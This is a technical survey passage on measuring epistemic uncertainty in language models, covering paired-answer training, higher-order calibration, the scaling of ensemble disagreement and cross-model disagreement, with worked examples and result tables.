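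The result depends heavily on the separator. In separate runs with LLaMA 7B and 30B, the AUC was 0.68 with the usual separator, a token that marks the beginning of a document. It fell to 0.62 with a token that marks the end of a document, and to 0.56 with no separator, which is no better than entropy alone.

Changing the hints had less effect. The AUC was 0.65 with only the top candidate, 0.70 when the model finished the sentence after each candidate, and still 0.61 with random tokens as hints. The random-token result fits poorly with the explanation behind the test, because a random token is usually not a plausible answer and a model using hints as evidence should mostly ignore it. Part of the signal may therefore be a general tendency to copy at certain kinds of position, whatever the hint is.

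The test failed on Pythia. With labels from the 12-billion-parameter model, its AUC on Wikipedia was 0.53 or 0.54 for three smaller models, and entropy alone did as well or better. On another test set, the AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.61. The Pythia models tend to repeat the hint verbatim whatever the prompt, so entropy falls even where the text could continue in several ways. Ahdritz and colleagues found no clear cause, but they suspect the separators used in training, because Pythia has only an end-of-text token, while LLaMA has separate tokens for the beginning and end of a document.

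An ordinary language model learns to copy only as far as copying helps it predict its training text, so it may not use a hint the way a rational reader would. Training a model on pairs of answers addresses this problem directly.

### Training on pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) collects two independent answers to each question and trains a model to predict both, letting it see the first when it predicts the second. The paper compares this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. How much the first answer changes the prediction of the second therefore measures what the model didn't know.

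The amount has an exact meaning if the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated. Among all the contexts where the model makes the same prediction for pairs, the true probability P of a given answer y may vary. The model assigns probability q₁(y) to y as the first answer, and q₂(y|y) to y as the second answer when shown y as the first.

Calibration means that q₁(y) equals the average of P over the group:

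q₁(y) = E[P].

Once the context is fixed, the two answers are independent, so both are y with probability P × P. Averaged over the group, this gives

q₁(y) q₂(y|y) = E[P²].

The variance of P is E[P²] − (E[P])². Substituting both lines gives

Var(P) = q₁(y) [q₂(y|y) − q₁(y)].

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the model's output. Since q₁(y) is the average of P, the variance is also the mean squared difference between the model's probability and the true one. The sum of this variance over all possible answers is the model's average excess risk under the Brier score. So two answers per question are enough to estimate excess risk without knowing the true distribution or having a better model.

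A model is predicting how three coins will land. One is fair, one always lands on the same side, and one lands on the same side 90% of the time. For the last two, the model doesn't know which side the coin favors, and both sides are equally likely. The model therefore gives heads a probability of 50% for all three.

| Coin | Heads on first toss | Heads on second toss, after heads | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
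|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Same side every time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Same side 90% of the time | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For the fair coin, the first toss doesn't change the prediction for the second, so the epistemic variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the coin that always lands on the same side, the first toss reveals which side that is, so the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Its square root, 0.5, is the difference between the 50% prediction and the true probability of 0 or 1.

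The last column uses a split from *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026). The variance of a single toss is m(1 − m), where m is the average probability of heads. It equals the average of P(1 − P), which is aleatoric, plus the variance of P, which is epistemic. Here the two parts always add up to 0.25.

The variance also limits how far individual predictions can be from the truth. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true probability is within √(Var(P)/0.05) of the model's prediction in at least 95% of contexts. For example, if a calibrated model gives heads a 50% probability and the variance is 0.0005, the true probability of heads is between 40% and 60% for at least 95% of such coins.

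All of this assumes the model is calibrated, but pairs are useful even when it isn't. Suppose heads is 1, tails is 0, and m is any prediction, however bad. For one coin, the average of (Y₁ − m)(Y₂ − m) is (P − m)², because the noise in the two tosses is independent and cancels out. Squaring the error of a single toss would leave the noise in. Johnson and colleagues use this product on a held-out set of pairs to correct a model's variance estimates. For questions with two possible answers, the corrected estimates give confidence intervals for the true probability that hold for most inputs, with no assumptions about the data.

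With one answer per question, such intervals can't be informative. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Barber that, when no input occurs twice, any interval for P that is valid without assumptions must also be valid as a prediction of the outcome itself. Since the outcome is either 0 or 1, the interval must include 0 or 1 with high probability, even if the true probability is always 50%.

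### Checking whole responses

In open-ended text, the exact wording of a response usually has a low probability even if the model knows the answer, so its variance is tiny whether or not the response is true. Johnson and colleagues therefore also use a ratio,

C(y) = q₁(y) / q₂(y|y).

For a calibrated model, C is between 0 and 1, and it is 1 only if the model's probability for y is correct. C also limits how often y is a response the true source would never give. By Cantelli's inequality, P is zero in at most a share Var(P)/(Var(P) + m²) of the contexts in the group, where m = q₁(y). The denominator is E[P²], so the share is at most 1 − C. For the coin that always lands on the same side, C is 0.5, and heads is indeed impossible for half of such coins.

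They tested the ratio with a small transformer (19 million parameters) trained to generate statements about the digits of π. The training responses were true, variously worded statements about the requested digit, and early digits came up more often than later ones. The model learned the 236th digit, which is 8, but not the 2,506th. The table shows how it scored some of its own responses.

| Digit | Response | Probability at first | Probability after seeing the same response | C |
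|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236th | "That's eight" | 5.7% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 2,506th | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 2,506th | "Sure, that's six" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.25 |
| 2,506th | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.09 |

For the digit the model knows, seeing the response first makes almost no difference. For the other digit, the ratio depends on how specific the response is. If all ten digits were equally likely, a calibrated model would have a C of 0.5 for "even" and 0.1 for any particular digit. Entropy can't distinguish the two cases, because the model's wording varies for both digits.

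Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 responses for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually a little below the limit of 1 − C. Filtering by this ratio left no more false statements than filtering by the response's probability, by its average probability per token, or by how many other samples had the same meaning.

The model's predictions for pairs were not perfectly calibrated, so some responses had a C above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Malformed responses occasionally had a C in the thousands, because the model was even less likely to produce such a response after being shown it. The researchers therefore recommend rejecting responses whose C is far from 1 in either direction.

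In another test, a larger transformer learned to imitate experts crossing a grid with a frozen lake in the middle. One part of the lake was unsafe, and its position changed between episodes. The experts always knew where it was, but the model was shown it only half the time. Both demonstrations in a training pair had the same unsafe part. When the unsafe part was hidden, paths across the lake had a low C, because one expert's crossing would reveal that the route was safe. Requiring C to be within 0.05 of 1 left only the paths around the lake. When the unsafe part was visible, the model crossed the lake as the experts did, though the strict threshold sometimes rejected safe paths.

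The lake experiment also shows that what counts as epistemic depends on what the two answers have in common. The model couldn't infer the hidden position from its input, so this uncertainty is irreducible given the context under the earlier definition, but pair prediction counts it as epistemic because both demonstrations depended on the same position. Similarly, two continuations by an author who had already decided what to say would agree much more than continuations by two different authors. If one annotator copied another, the pair would make an open question look like one with a single answer.

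### Pairs of labels for ambiguous images

Besides the artificial tasks with the lake and the digits of π, Johnson and colleagues used real human answers from CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. With that many labels, the squared error of a prediction can be measured almost directly. Both pair models trained on two randomly chosen labels at a time. One was an ordinary image network, and the other used SNGP, a design that approximates a Gaussian process in its last layer.

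The table compares each method's predicted epistemic variance with its actual squared error, both summed over the ten labels. The harder version adds extra classes and scrambles the middle of each picture.

| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
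| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, while its estimate of that error stayed the same. The pair models' estimates rose with their errors. The average estimate and average error could match by luck, but the pair models also did best when the researchers sorted predictions by estimated variance and compared estimate and error in each group. On the easier version, the calibration error of the pair models was 0.018 for the ordinary network and 0.009 for SNGP, compared with 0.039 for the ensemble. Training on pairs reduced accuracy little or not at all. The pair models sometimes overfit and predicted negative variances, so the researchers added a small penalty to discourage this.

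### Higher-order calibration

Pairs reveal the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group of contexts. More answers per context reveal more about how those probabilities are distributed. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, developed this into a general theory. (The lead author also led the work on probes and the ICLT, with a different team.)

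Their example is a model that looks at an X-ray and predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Either the X-ray is ambiguous even to an expert, or the answer is clear to an expert but not to the model. A higher-order predictor can express the difference because it outputs a mixture of distributions instead of a single one. The mixture would contain only "50%" for ambiguous X-rays, and would be half "0%" and half "100%" for X-rays that an expert could read.

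The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs for which it outputs the same mixture, the true distributions occur in exactly the proportions that the mixture gives. For example, among all X-rays for which it outputs half "0%" and half "100%", half must show bones that certainly don't need a cast and half must show bones that certainly do.

This leads to a guarantee about the usual way of splitting a mixture's uncertainty. Let p be a distribution drawn from the predicted mixture and p̄ the average of all of them. Then

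H(p̄) = E H(p) + E KL(p ‖ p̄).

If the predictor is higher-order calibrated, the first term on the right equals the average true entropy of the inputs in the group, which is their aleatoric uncertainty. The second term equals the average divergence of their true distributions from the average prediction, which is the excess risk of predicting p̄ for all of them. This is also the information that a calibrated language model's output leaves out. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data or how the predictor was built, so it also applies to an ensemble that passes the calibration test.

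Correct estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are also enough to prove higher-order calibration, but only if they are correct for every concave measure of entropy. One measure isn't enough, because a model could put all its probability on the wrong answer to every question whose answer is certain, and its estimate of zero aleatoric uncertainty would still be correct.

### How many answers are enough?

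Nobody observes the true distributions, so Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues define a weaker condition that can be tested on data with k independent answers for each input. A predictor is calibrated to order k if its output matches how often each possible set of k answers occurs. This is ordinary calibration when k = 1 and the condition pair prediction requires when k = 2, and it approaches full higher-order calibration as k grows.

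Two answers are enough if the measure of aleatoric uncertainty is the Brier entropy, 4p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no question, because its average depends only on the averages of p and p². Shannon entropy, used everywhere else in this comparison of models, needs more. Take two groups of yes-or-no questions:

- In the first group, the true probability of "yes" is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.1 for the other half.
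- In the second, it is 1 for 32% of the questions, 0 for another 32% and 0.5 for the remaining 36%.

Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so they look identical from two answers per question. They also look identical from three, which are all "yes" 36.5% of the time in both groups. But the average true entropy is 0.47 bits in the first group and 0.36 bits in the second. Four answers per question would show a difference, because all four are "yes" 32.8% of the time in the first group and 34.3% in the second.

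The number of answers needed for Shannon entropy is roughly proportional to (1/ε)^1.39, where ε is the permitted error, and the number of inputs can grow exponentially in that quantity. Brier entropy needs less data, but still a lot. The theorem guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence when there are about 74,000 pairs from each group of inputs that receive the same prediction. This guarantee covers the worst case, so much smaller samples may work in practice.

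Ciosek and colleagues studied how many pairs it takes to check a predictor's variance estimates for yes-or-no questions. They first add a little random noise to the predictor's outputs, because without some smoothing the error of the check might never shrink. The error then falls roughly as 1/√n with n pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. They prove that no method can improve on that rate. The same pairs can also be used to correct the predictor's mean and variance.

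Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues used two datasets to measure the effect of more answers: CIFAR-10H and FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each labelled for emotion by ten people. They trained an ordinary classifier with one label per image and grouped the images by its predictions. Within each group, they used the sets of k answers from some images to estimate the average entropy of the others. The table shows the average error of these estimates.

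| Answers per image | Error on CIFAR-10H | Error on FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 4 | not reported | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.158 | not reported |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | not reported |

With one answer per image, the error on FER+ is about as large as the average entropy, 0.6 nats. On CIFAR-10H, the error with two answers per image is about the same as that of an ensemble of eight networks (0.308), and with five answers it is much lower.

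The lowest errors are partly a product of the method, which treats each set of answers as the full distribution and so underestimates entropy when the set is small. For example, two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits instead of 1. The "true" entropies came from the same limited set of answers, at least 50 per image on CIFAR-10H and ten on FER+, so the last figure in each column compares two estimates with similar biases.

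### Repeated answers or a better model

These methods need repeated true answers to the same question instead of a better model, and free-form text rarely has them. People can write more continuations, but these may only be guesses, as in the Provo Corpus. Repeated answers are easier to collect when several experts can answer a question separately, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Some questions, such as whether a patient recovers, can't have repeated answers because each patient has only one outcome.

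Larger vocabularies require more answers per input. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues prove that calibration to order k implies full higher-order calibration up to an extra error of at most V/(2√k), where V is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, 100 answers per input reduce this bound to 0.1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same guarantee would take more than 60 billion answers per context. The bound therefore offers no practical guarantee for language, although it is probably very loose there because most tokens are implausible in any given context.

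A larger model can supply any number of sampled answers, an approach Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues suggest for training a small model to imitate a large one. But the larger model then stands in for the truth again, with the errors already described. Sampling is also unnecessary for a single next token, because the larger model outputs the whole distribution. Sampled pairs make more sense for long responses, which have too many possibilities to list.

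Single answers can test part of what a higher-order predictor reports. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration for yes-or-no questions. Among all the questions for which a model outputs the same distribution over probabilities, the observed frequency of "yes" must equal the mean of that distribution. This can expose a model whose reported uncertainty is related to the outcome in a way its mean prediction doesn't capture. But it can't check whether the amount of uncertainty is right. For the three coins above, a model passes whether it reports an epistemic variance of 0 for all of them or 0.25 for all of them, because half of all tosses land heads.

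Repeated answers, when available, come from the true source, so they don't share a reference model's gaps in knowledge. They also capture capacity error, which an ensemble can miss. Once trained, a pair model scores a response only twice, while the ICLT needs an extra run for every candidate, on a prompt about twice as long.

A reference model can still distinguish contexts that the small model treats alike, which these methods can't do. In the earlier example, a model gives one answer 99% probability in each of 100 contexts and is wrong in one of them. A calibrated pair model reports the same variance of 0.0099 for that answer in all 100. This is the correct average, but it doesn't show which context contains the mistake. A reference model that gives the right answers would identify that context.

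## What disagreement among equal-sized models misses

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty without a larger model or repeated answers is to train several models of the same size and measure how much they disagree. The models in this ensemble usually differ only in random seed, which sets their initial weights and the order of their training text. When they disagree, at least some of them are wrong, because they can't all match the true distribution. But measuring disagreement misses any errors that all the models share.

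The earlier model was too small to tell two kinds of context apart, so it had 1 bit of capacity error. Ten such models, all trained well, would agree perfectly, but each would still have that bit left to learn. Models can also share an error because the text they all trained on lacks a fact.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, points out that the usual method misclassifies this kind of error. That method counts the members' average entropy as aleatoric and only their disagreement as epistemic, so it would classify the whole bit in the example above as aleatoric.

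### Splitting a model's reducible loss

To find out how much error an ensemble can detect, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare the members' losses with the loss of their pooled prediction. Arithmetic pooling averages the members' probabilities. Geometric pooling averages their log probabilities and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

q_G(y) = (1/Z) exp[(1/S) Σ log q_s(y)].

The sum runs over the S members, and Z is the total of the unscaled values over all tokens. If the next token is y, the pool's loss is

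−log q_G(y) = −(1/S) Σ log q_s(y) + log Z.

The first term on the right is the members' average loss on that token, so pooling lowers the loss by −log Z relative to that average, whichever token came next. This reduction is the ensemble spread at that context. It equals the average KL divergence from the pool to the members, and is zero if the members agree exactly and positive otherwise. With arithmetic pooling, the reduction depends on which token came next.

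For example, suppose two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for "yes" and the same for "no", so Z is 0.6. The pool gives each answer 50%, and the spread is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits.

Now average over contexts, and write L̄ for the members' average loss, L(q_G) for the pool's loss and E for the floor. Subtracting and adding the pool's loss gives

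L̄ − E = [L̄ − L(q_G)] + [L(q_G) − E].

The left-hand side is the members' average reducible loss. The first bracket is the spread, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the visible part because it shows up as disagreement. The second bracket is the invisible part, the reducible loss that the pool still has. The split is exact for any set of models, whether or not they are calibrated.

The table applies it to single contexts with two possible answers. The loss columns are in bits.

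| True probability of "yes" | Members' probabilities of "yes" | Visible | Invisible | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.74 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.74 | 1 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0 | 6.64 | 0% |

The spread between the same two predictions can account for all of the members' error or less than half of it, depending on the true distribution. We can compute the spread from the predictions alone, but to compute its share of the error we also need the true distribution or, for averages, the floor.

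### Eight training runs of one Pythia model

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread among the eight training runs of the 405-million-parameter Pythia model. The runs had an average loss of 0.58780 nats per byte on the August 2026 web passages, and their geometric pool had a loss of 0.56178, so the spread is 0.02602 nats per byte.

The spread among eight models understates how much such models vary, because each model pulls the average towards itself. For S independent samples, the variance around their own mean is on average (S − 1)/S of the true variance. The researchers therefore multiply the spread by S/(S − 1), here 8/7, which gives 0.02974. This correction is approximate because the spread behaves like a variance only when the models' predictions are close together.

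If we take DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss of 0.33373 nats per byte as the floor, the members' reducible loss averages 0.25407 nats per byte. Disagreement among the members captures 0.02974 of that (11.7%) and misses the remaining 0.22433 (88.3%).

Disagreement among eight copies of a small model reveals 11.0% of the model's ignorance at the central floor and 9.1% at the lowest. The share rises with the floor, so it is largest at 0.33373, the highest floor in the retained range. The gap in loss between the small model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base captured at least 78%, so comparison with one much stronger model reveals far more of the small model's ignorance than comparison among its copies.

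The true share for Pythia may be slightly higher, because the researchers left out runs whose loss was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median. Removing unusual runs can reduce the measured disagreement.

### How the two parts shrink with size

The first of the paper's three power laws is that spread falls with the number of parameters N roughly as N^(−γ). Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread for 72 groups of public models and 35 settings of their own character-level models. On the recent web passages, γ was 0.082 for the character-level models, 0.118 for pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, 0.138 for Pythia, 0.152 and 0.162 for the two DataDecide series, and 0.200 for Delphi. A model ten times larger has 17% less spread at the lowest of these values and 37% less at the highest. None of these results depends on the floor. Arithmetic pooling and BALD, the mutual-information score,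 gave similar trends.

Other changes mattered less. In the character-level models, spread hardly changed once a model had trained on about 25 bytes of text per parameter. For three Qwen pairs, spread dropped as the context grew to about 16 tokens, then changed little up to 32,768. Spread was higher on specialised material such as chess games, folk tunes in letter notation and formal proofs, but it still fell as model size increased.

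Disagreement among equal-sized models may decline slowly as models grow because of difficult tokens. The researchers sorted tokens into six groups by the entropy of OLMo-7B's predictions and followed each group across Pythia sizes. Disagreement fell quickly on the easy tokens and slowly on the hard ones, so the hard tokens made up a growing share of the total. It is still unclear why the overall decline should follow a power law.

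*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) found that ensemble uncertainty follows power laws, for example in image classifiers trained on more and more data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such laws describe only the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement among the ensemble's models.

Their second power law describes the invisible part, which falls faster, as N^(−α). The table gives both exponents from the 28 settings used to fit the floor and from the character-level models. The last column is an extrapolation, since none of these fits includes a model close to a trillion parameters.

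| Family | Visible part, γ | Invisible part, α | Visible share extrapolated to a trillion parameters (range over floors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |
| DataDecide, C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Qwen pairs | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |

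Pythia's γ is 0.200 here but 0.138 above because this fit leaves out the two smallest of the five model sizes. Dropping two points changes γ a lot, so the exponents are less certain than their three decimal places suggest.

### Does the visible share grow?

Disagreement shrinks as models grow, but the error it misses shrinks faster, so disagreement should reveal a larger share of the error in larger models. With the floor at 0.33373, the measured share rises from 8.1% in Pythia's smallest seed group to 11.7% in its largest, and from 9.3% in Delphi models with 447 million parameters to 14.4% in those with 9.7 billion.

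A trillion parameters is almost 2,500 times the size of the largest Pythia model in the fit. If the fitted exponents held up to that size, the visible part of the error would shrink to about a fifth of its present size and the invisible part to about a ninth. The visible share would rise from 11% to 19% at the central floor. Even for the Qwen pairs, which have the highest projected visible share, two thirds of the error would still be invisible.

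Whether the share of reducible loss visible as spread grows with model size depends on the assumed loss floor. Between the Pythia models with 70 million and 405 million parameters, spread fell by 30% and total loss by 22%. If the floor is zero, all of the loss is reducible, and the visible share falls from 5.6% to 5.1%. If the floor is 0.33373, the reducible loss falls by 40%, and the share rises from 10.0% to 11.7%. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set the floor to zero, the trend reverses from rising to falling in all four groups of public models.

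A floor of zero is unrealistic because it would mean that the context always determines the next token. The floor at which the trend reverses ranges from 0.144 nats per byte for the Qwen pairs to 0.204 for Delphi, which is below the lowest floor in the retained range, 0.260. The direction of the trend is therefore fairly reliable, but its steepness is not.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the visible share without a floor, by dividing spread by the divergence from a fixed reference model. This estimate rose with size in all five families. The rise is weaker support than it seems, because the divergence from a fixed reference leaves out a growing share of the error as the small models improve, which inflates the estimate.

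The form of the law is also unsettled. The projections assume that the visible and invisible parts each follow a power law, but a single power law for total reducible loss fits the measured losses about equally well. In that case, the ratio of spread to reducible loss would eventually exceed 100%, which is impossible, so at least one of the laws would have to break down before then.

If the laws do hold, pooling several models should eventually give lower loss than one larger model that uses the same total resources. Most of the measured ensembles still did worse than the larger model. One pair of DataDecide models, with 371 million parameters each, had a loss 0.0056 nats per byte lower than a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. But the pair only tied with a 598-million-parameter model that was trained on more text with about the same total computing power. For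 Pythia models trained on the same text, a pair is predicted to overtake a single model somewhere between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member.

### When models share part of their training

Training several models from scratch is expensive, so many methods start from one partly trained model and let copies of it diverge. The third power law measures how much diversity this loses. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character-level models of six sizes to 200 bytes per parameter and saved copies after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter. Each copy trained on the same remaining text in a different order. The researchers then compared its disagreement with the original against the disagreement between two fully independent runs. The share of spread lost was approximately

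0.857 × (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the fraction of training that the models share. Branching halfway loses about 63% of the spread but saves only a quarter of the computing power needed to train a pair. Branching after a tenth of training loses about 31%, and branching with a tenth remaining loses about 82%.

The law can't hold all the way to the end, because the models are identical there and the loss of spread must be 100%, while the law gives 86%. It is also based on one original model and one independent comparison per size. The fit excludes the smallest size, where the earliest branch had slightly more spread than the independent pair.

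LoRA ensembles lose even more of the spread between independent runs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices that adjust them. For the five larger model sizes, the researchers trained pairs of LoRA adapters starting from the copies saved after 125 bytes per parameter. On held-out educational web text, these pairs kept 9% to 18% of the independent runs' spread, while copies with all their weights free to change kept 25% to 38%. The adapters also used a different optimiser setup, so the smaller number of trainable weights may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any method that estimates uncertainty by varying one finished model.

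Rewarding disagreement during training is one way to try to restore the lost diversity, but it hardly improved the pool at any of four model sizes. The reward raised spread to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, but the members' average loss also rose, by 93% to 106% of the added spread. The models disagreed more mainly because the rewarded copies had become worse. Adding errors that the members don't share raises the visible share, so a higher share is not always an improvement.

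### Collapsing disagreement in large networks

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues are fairly optimistic about ensembles of large models, but Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, warns that disagreement in large networks may almost disappear while errors remain. He calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

His argument starts with ensembles of ensembles. Suppose 24 networks are divided into groups, and we measure how much the groups' average predictions differ. With groups of one, this is ordinary disagreement. As the groups grow, each average approaches the same overall mean, so the differences between groups shrink toward zero, even though the networks have learned nothing new. For independent members, the variance of an average over 12 networks is a twelfth of the variance of one network's prediction.

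Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work internally like an ensemble, averaging over many components whose separate predictions would differ. Several such networks would then be like an ensemble of ensembles, and their predictions would agree even where the networks have learned little.

He tested the explicit version on 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from 1 network to 12, they disagreed far less about photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement became somewhat less useful for distinguishing those photographs from familiar ones. The experiment on wider networks used ensembles of ten small classifiers of handwritten digits. Disagreement fell as the networks got wider, although their accuracy stayed about the same. But the uncertainty scores became slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen, so disagreement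 can shrink and still rank inputs well.

Kirsch looked for the hidden ensemble by searching one wide digit classifier for ten smaller networks that were each accurate but as different from one another as possible. Their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks, but their combined entropy was worse than the original network's at detecting unfamiliar pictures. A similar method gave mixed results on large pretrained image models. Kirsch says the results are consistent with implicit averaging but don't prove that it causes the collapse. He did not test language models.

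The shrinking disagreement among language models fits Kirsch's observation, but their loss is also falling. In the digit experiment, accuracy barely changed as disagreement fell, so disagreement probably revealed a smaller share of the errors in wider networks. In language models, error appears to fall faster than disagreement. Whether collapse is a problem therefore depends on how fast disagreement falls relative to error.

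*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of graph neural networks, which are designed for data made up of linked points. When the test data shifted away from the training data, errors grew but the members' predictions still agreed, and pooling them reduced the loss by less than 3%.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that ensemble disagreement doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty at all. In its analysis, disagreement understates epistemic uncertainty where training determines the prediction. Elsewhere, disagreement reflects the random initial weights, and a training setting determines its size. The claim seems too strong for language models, because disagreement predicted divergence from a reference model better than entropy did in the largest public models tested.

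*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. It separates variation due to randomness in training from variation due to which data the model was trained on, and finds that ensembles capture the first kind, which appears to be larger. But neither kind includes capacity error, so an ensemble could capture most of this variation and still miss most of the reducible loss.

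### Disagreement across model families

Models from different companies differ in training data, architecture and post-training, so they might share fewer errors than copies that differ only in seed. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model was tested on 100 prompts from each of ten tasks, including factual questions, mathematics, translation and summaries.

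They compared whole answers instead of next-token probabilities. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists measured how close the answers were in meaning. For each prompt, they computed three scores for the model under test:

- Self-disagreement is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers, and serves as the aleatoric estimate.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models.
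- The cross-model term, their epistemic estimate, is total uncertainty minus self-disagreement.

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.60 to the other models' answers, its self-disagreement is 0.05, its total uncertainty is 0.40, and the cross-model term is 0.35.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared self-disagreement over ten answers from one model with total uncertainty over two answers from each of five models, so that both measures used ten answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether the answers were right. Across all models and tasks, self-disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.707, and total uncertainty did so with an AUC of 0.746. Total uncertainty's largest average gain in AUC was 0.15, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Two other tasks had gains of 0.14 and 0.13, but the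 models were right on 91% to 97% of those prompts, so each of those AUCs depends on fewer than ten wrong answers.

The most useful finding is that the cross-model term was significantly higher for confidently wrong answers than for confidently right ones. This comparison covered the 5% of cases with the lowest self-disagreement, where the model gave practically the same answer every time. The difference was smaller where self-disagreement was higher.

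Asking the same model repeatedly worked less well than asking several models once. On a set of trivia questions, self-disagreement over 20 answers had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.84 for the five models, while total uncertainty with one answer from each model had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.93. Copies of the same model with random noise added to their weights helped less than models from other families, which fits the finding that models with a shared history have little diversity.

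But cross-model disagreement doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. On its own, the cross-model term had an average AUC of only 0.52 or 0.53 on several tasks, including mathematics problems. It worked best where questions had one right answer and the models tended to get the same questions right. Two models can write different summaries that are both right. Subtracting self-disagreement should correct for this, but a tuned model may write nearly the same summary every time even though many others would be just as good. The variation then appears only between models, so the method counts it as epistemic.

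Pooling different families also complicates the split into visible and invisible loss. If one member is much better than the rest, a large spread may mostly reflect that difference in quality, and the pool may do worse than its best member. According to the fitted laws, the Qwen pairs, which combine two generations with different training, had about 40% more spread than Delphi's seed groups at 10 billion parameters. The pairs' high visible share is therefore not directly comparable with the shares for models that differ only in seed.

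Models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the wrong options at random. For a second set of 349 models, tested on harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is natural because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even after controlling for shared companies and architectures. Adding model families to the comparison may therefore help less as models improve.

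Models also tend to make similar errors when they estimate quantities instead of choosing from a list. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less affected by extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families.

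In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but when most of the others give the same wrong answer, their low disagreement makes it look reliable.

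## Choosing training text, routing tokens and flagging errors

Comparing a weaker model with a stronger one has practical uses beyond measuring ignorance, such as choosing training text. If a reference model predicts a token much better than the model in training does, training on that token will probably still improve the model.

### Skipping noisy and already learnt examples

A common way to speed up training is to pick the examples on which the model has the highest loss. This can backfire on web data, where many of those examples have wrong or ambiguous labels that no amount of training would make predictable. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, therefore subtract the loss of a reference model trained on separate data from the same source, called the holdout set:

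score = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model.

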